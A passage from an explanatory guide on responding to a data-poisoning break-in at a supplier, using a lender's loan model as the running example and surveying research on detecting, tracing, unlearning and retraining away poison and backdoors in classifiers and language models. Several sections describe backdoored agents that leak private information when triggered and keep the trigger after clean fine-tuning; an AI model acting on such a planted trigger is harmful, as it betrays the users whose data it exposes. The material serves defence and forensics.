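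For the loan model, a cap on the whole file is far too loose. A 10% cap allows 100,000 records, and 50 invented defaulters are enough to distort the district. The lender has to apply the cap within each group that matters, and even there it has limited power. If a bad supplier has a share c of the district's records and marks all of them as defaults, the rate rises to

5% + 95%·c.

If each supplier is capped at 10% of the district's records, the rate is 14.5%, and with 15 equal suppliers it falls to 11.3%. To keep the rate below the lender's 8% cut-off, no supplier could have more than about 3.2% of the records, which would take at least 32 suppliers.

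The lender can get some of the benefit of voting without training extra models. It can calculate the district's default rate separately for each supplier and compare the median with the rate in the merged file. If one supplier of 15 marks all its borrowers as defaulters, the merged rate rises to 11.3% while the median stays close to 5%.

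## What to do after a supplier reports a break-in

Even a lender that caps its suppliers and compares their default rates may learn one morning that an intruder was in its broker's database last month. By then the broker's data may be part of a model that decides applications every day. NCSC New Zealand and its partners advise organisations to have an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. The lender's plan could have six steps:

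1. **Stop intake.** Refuse new files from the broker and from any supplier that resells its records, pause training jobs that read them, and cancel any login the broker has to the lender's systems.
2. **Preserve copies.** Save and sign every past delivery, the models trained on them, and the applications those models have decided. Ask the broker to keep its damaged database too.
3. **Establish when the intruder could write.** This period may be longer than the one in the broker's notice.
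4. **Find the affected deliveries and models.**
5. **Test the models.**
6. **Keep, repair, roll back or retrain** each model.

If the lender still has an older model that is probably clean, it can switch to that model on the first day and do the rest of the work with less time pressure.

### An intrusion from 1 to 7 May

Suppose the broker reports that an intruder had access from 1 to 7 May. The lender took deliveries on 20 April, 4 May and 20 May, and trained a separate model on each. The second model has been in use since 10 May, and the lender has not yet released the third.

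The 4 May delivery is suspect because the intruder was inside the broker's systems when the broker produced it. The 20 May delivery is also suspect, because any record the intruder altered stays altered in the database after they are removed, and the broker copies it into every later file. The intruder may also have kept a stolen password that worked after 7 May. The lender could trust the 20 May file more if the broker had first restored its database from a copy made before the break-in and then checked each later update.

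The 20 April delivery is a clean baseline only if the intruder really arrived on 1 May. If the broker keeps its logs for 30 days and began investigating on 31 May, its oldest log entry is from 1 May, and "access from 1 May" may mean only that the log starts there. If the intruder arrived in March, all three files could contain the same false records, and comparing the files would not reveal them. The lender should ask what evidence supports the start date. If the evidence is weak, the lender needs an older delivery or the branches' own books as a baseline.

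If the date holds, the lender compares each file with the next, record by record. It counts a difference as explained if the change log has an entry for it and a branch can confirm the change:

| Difference | 20 April to 4 May | Unexplained | 4 May to 20 May | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records | 9,050 | 50 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Missing records | 310 | 0 | 420 | 40 |
| Changed values or labels | 1,412 | 12 | 1,912 | 12 |

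The 12 unexplained changes in the last row affect the same 12 records, which had false values in the 4 May file and their old values again in the 20 May file. Comparing only the April file with the latest one would miss the false values, although the model in use was trained on them.

Confirming every change with a branch would take too long, so the lender can concentrate on changes logged from 1 to 7 May. If there are 5,600 of these and a random sample of 1,680 contains no false ones, the lender can be 95% confident that at most about 10 of the 5,600 are false. Checking the sample would take 140 hours at five minutes per change.

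The lender then lists everything that used either suspect file, including the two later models, any test set drawn from the files, and any model trained on the answers of a model already on the list. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised language model can pass on its planted behaviour through the synthetic training data it generates.

### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the lender can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 0.3% of similar cases. But that estimate doesn't cover inputs with a hidden trigger unless the tester happens to include the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on poisoned data did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without it.

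Banerjee and Aarne consider tests that only examine a model's answers inadequate for finding backdoors, and prefer methods that also examine its internal numbers. Those methods can raise many false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues tried one called Watch the Weights, which looks for inputs that strongly activate whatever fine-tuning changed in a model. It flagged every task that contained the trigger, but also 97% of harmless airline-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute this to the data used to set the method's baseline for normal inputs, which came from different tasks. A developer with better examples of normal use might get fewer false alarms.

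The lender knows which records changed, so it can do better than a general test. It can test the May model on verified loans that resemble the 102 unexplained cases, counting the 12 reversed records once. It can also rerun every application since 10 May through the April model and compare the decisions. Of about 7,500 applications, only seven or eight would come from the district. If the May model refused all of them and the April model accepts most, the lender has probably found the damage, which would not show in the overall approval rate. The rerun can also expose a trigger the attacker has already used, since the saved applications contain it.

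For the lender's assistant, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) offers a test that does not need the training data. It has two stages:

1. Run the fine-tuned model and its base model on a list of tasks, and rank the tasks by how much their predictions for the next word differ.
2. On the highest-ranked tasks, look for content that keeps appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but not in the base model's.

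The evaluation covered 216 poisoned models from two families. The method suits poison that affects a whole task, such as by making every summary mention one company. It would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, or poison that was already in the base model.

### Tracing a bad output to training records

When a model has already made a suspicious error, investigators can work backwards from it. Influence estimates approximate how much each training record contributed to one output. In the standard version, the score of record z for a bad output x is

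gₓᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z is the gradient for record z, which lists how the model's error on that record would change with each of the model's adjustable numbers. gₓ is the gradient for the bad output, and H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. A high score means that learning from z also pushed the model towards the bad output. The method is closely related to the shortcut Broderick and colleagues used to find influential survey responses.

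Influence estimates often fail on neural networks. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) used them to trace a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. Precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that were flagged) were both below 69%. On the larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. The researchers think the method does badly because poisoned records work as a group, so no single record has much effect.

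Their own method therefore eliminates groups of innocent records:

1. Compute a gradient for each record that shows how the model would change if it had learned nothing from that record.
2. Use these gradients to sort the records into two clusters.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it forgets one cluster.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
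5. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when no more clusters can be removed.

Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, the method had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8%. The average time to trace one error ranged from 2 minutes to 3.5 hours, depending on the dataset. In a face-recognition test, removing the few poisoned photographs that the method missed lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%.

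High precision matters because a false result could lead a buyer to accuse an honest supplier. The buyer can identify the source by combining the traced data with records of who delivered what. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace an error directly to the participants who caused it, which is closer to what a buyer with 15 suppliers wants to know.

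Shan and colleagues' method needs the finished model, all its training data and an error that somebody has noticed. The lender may never notice one, because a reliable borrower whom the model wrongly refuses gets no loan and so can't show that they would have repaid it. The experiments on backdoors with false labels also used a poison rate of 10%, which would be 100,000 records in the loan file, so they provide little evidence about whether the method could find 50.

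### Tracing in language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepT, a tracing method for language models. For each training example, RepT records the model's internal representation of the prompt and how that representation would have to change for the model to begin the given answer. It does the same for the bad output, then ranks the training examples by their similarity to it.

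RepT and influence estimates were tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a backdoor. At least 99.9% of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned, compared with 3–5% for influence estimates, which was no better than picking examples at random. Influence estimates did better on factual errors, such as examples giving "Na" as the symbol for silver. Between 76% and 98% of their ten highest-ranked examples contained the error, but only 35–43% of their top 100 did.

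RepT took 22 minutes on one of the 7-billion-parameter models and about five hours on a 70-billion-parameter model. It has to calculate values for every training example, so it would need far more computation on a pretraining collection.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for models that complete code. It needs only the fine-tuning files and the reported bad completion. A separate language model describes what is unsafe about the completion, a search finds the 500 most similar fine-tuning files, and the language model then judges whether each file does the same unsafe thing.

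In tests with 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Shan and colleagues' method missed 17–89%. After the researchers removed the traced files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Tracing one completion cost $0.33.

The CodeTracer paper describes false alarms as near zero, but in one test the tool flagged 40 clean files. That is a tiny share of 80,000 but twice the number of poisoned files, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Deleting 40 extra files does no harm, but a buyer should read the flagged files before blaming anyone. An attacker could also submit a made-up complaint to get good data removed.

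CodeTracer relies on the poison resembling the bad output, so it would probably fail on data like that in *Phantom Transfer*, where the poisoned answers never mentioned the planted preference. The method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on resemblance. It trains the model slightly towards and away from the output in question, then measures which training examples the model now predicts better or worse. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that tracing after the fact becomes unstable when a model goes through several stages of training, and instead trains the model to report where its data came from. A developer would have to set this up before the break-in.

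### Whether unlearning removes poison

Once investigators have found the poisoned records, they may try unlearning instead of retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

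The experiments used four kinds of poison. One lowered general accuracy, one caused errors on chosen images, and one planted a trigger word in a language model. The fourth was harmless random noise added to training records. The noise leaves a measurable trace in the model, so researchers can use it to check whether a method has removed a record's influence. The models were GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

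The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack on general accuracy:

| Repair | 1.5% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| More training on the clean records | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to imitate the old model only on clean records | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.90% | 43.26% |
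| Gradient ascent and two related methods | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Further training on clean records recovered 80–87% of the lost accuracy, so the paper's title is too pessimistic about this kind of damage. Several other methods left the model less accurate than the attack had, and three reduced its accuracy to chance.

Results were worse for integrity effects. More training on clean records usually left the targeted errors in place, even though the model's general accuracy looked good. Gradient ascent reduced targeted errors in the image classifier but did not help GPT-2 in the same way. No method matched retraining across all the attacks. Most of the methods appeared to work on a standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still recognises a record it was trained on, but the noise test showed that traces remained.

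Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why repairing a poisoned model can fail. Poisoned records change a model more than ordinary ones do, so a short repair cannot undo the change. They also move the model in directions that clean records barely affect, so training on clean records does not reverse the movement. Tests on simpler models supported both explanations.

*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that results depend heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when removing the influence of 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when removing that of 5,000.

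### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data would stop agents from leaking private information when triggered. They trained models on heavily poisoned sessions, then fine-tuned the customer-service agent on up to 5,000 clean examples and the web agent on its original dataset with all the poison removed. Afterwards, the trigger still worked in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in 100% of web tasks, although the agents got better at their ordinary work.

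The starting models had learned from data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, which may have made the backdoor unusually hard to remove. A second test started with a model trained on data that was only 5% poisoned. It used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for each shop task it completed. After three rounds, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the trigger's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so nothing in the training discouraged the agent from responding to it.

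### Rolling back or retraining

Rolling back means returning to a model saved before the suspect data arrived. It is fast and removes all of that data's influence, but it discards whatever the model has learned since. The lender would lose little by returning to its April model, which lacks about 20,000 of the newest loans, roughly 2% of the file. Rolling back a fraud-detection model may lose more, because fraudsters change their methods quickly.

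The right choice depends on what the investigation finds:

| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Keep | The model never used a suspect delivery, or the lender has confirmed the changed records |
| Repair | The damage is a general loss of accuracy, or the lender needs a temporary measure while it prepares a replacement |
| Roll back | A saved model predates the intrusion and is still good enough to use |
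| Retrain | The poison may have planted a targeted error or a backdoor, and no suitable older model exists |

In the last case, retraining without the suspect data is the only well-supported remedy, though it doesn't always have to start from the beginning. If a labelling firm's data entered only during instruction tuning, the developer can go back to the model from before that stage and redo the training from there. If the poison was in the pretraining text, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) from before the model was trained on it, or start again.

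Retraining the loan model takes little computing, so most of the cost is staff time for checking and approving the new version. By a common estimate, training a language model takes six calculations per parameter per token. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²² calculations. If each processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second and costs $2 an hour, training takes roughly 14,000 processor-hours, or $28,000. Training a model with one trillion parameters, with the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, costs about $170 million before post-training and testing.

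Retraining can also fail because, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, any poison the developer misses will put the trigger into the new model. If an intruder planted 1,250 documents and the developer found 80% of them, 250 would remain, as many as Souly and colleagues needed to poison models of every size they tested. The developer should therefore leave out the whole suspect delivery, not only the records it has traced. The lender could retrain on the April file and add new loans that the branches have confirmed.

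Schoepf and Foster also designed an unlearning method for cases where the developer has identified only some of the poisoned data. It reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. This may help when retraining is too expensive, but a trigger the developer hasn't tested for could still work after unlearning.

Partition-and-vote training can also greatly reduce the computation needed for retraining. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) note in a review of unlearning that deleting a record then requires retraining only one model. If the lender has one voting model per supplier, it can remove the broker's vote and continue with the other 14. It has to retrain nearly every model if it instead assigned records to groups by hash.

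### Records to keep before a break-in

None of this works if the lender starts keeping records after the broker calls. Banerjee and Aarne propose most of the records in this table for makers of advanced AI systems. The last row is an addition for the lender:

| Record | Use after a break-in |
|---|---|
| Copies of the data in several places, on storage that nobody can overwrite | Comparing deliveries |
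| The source address and time of each web page, and the model that wrote each synthetic example | Finding everything that came from an affected source |
| A log of every filter and conversion applied to the data | Separating the lender's own changes from the supplier's |
| Signed checkpoints, with their data sources, settings and test results | Rolling back, and finding which models used a delivery |
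| The inputs and answers of the model in use | Finding an error to trace, and reviewing past decisions |

A developer can also plant known bad samples to check that data filters still work, since an intruder may have tampered with the filters. If a filter starts letting these samples through, the developer should investigate the filter and recheck the data it has approved.

The most complete version of Banerjee and Aarne's proposal would save the model's weights, data batches and random choices at every training step. They acknowledge that this would probably require too much storage for a large model. They also note that training runs are hard to repeat exactly, so an auditor who gets a slightly different model cannot easily tell whether somebody interfered. A compromise that needs less storage is to save a checkpoint just before each new supplier's data enters training. After a break-in,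 the developer can return to that checkpoint and repeat only the training that followed.
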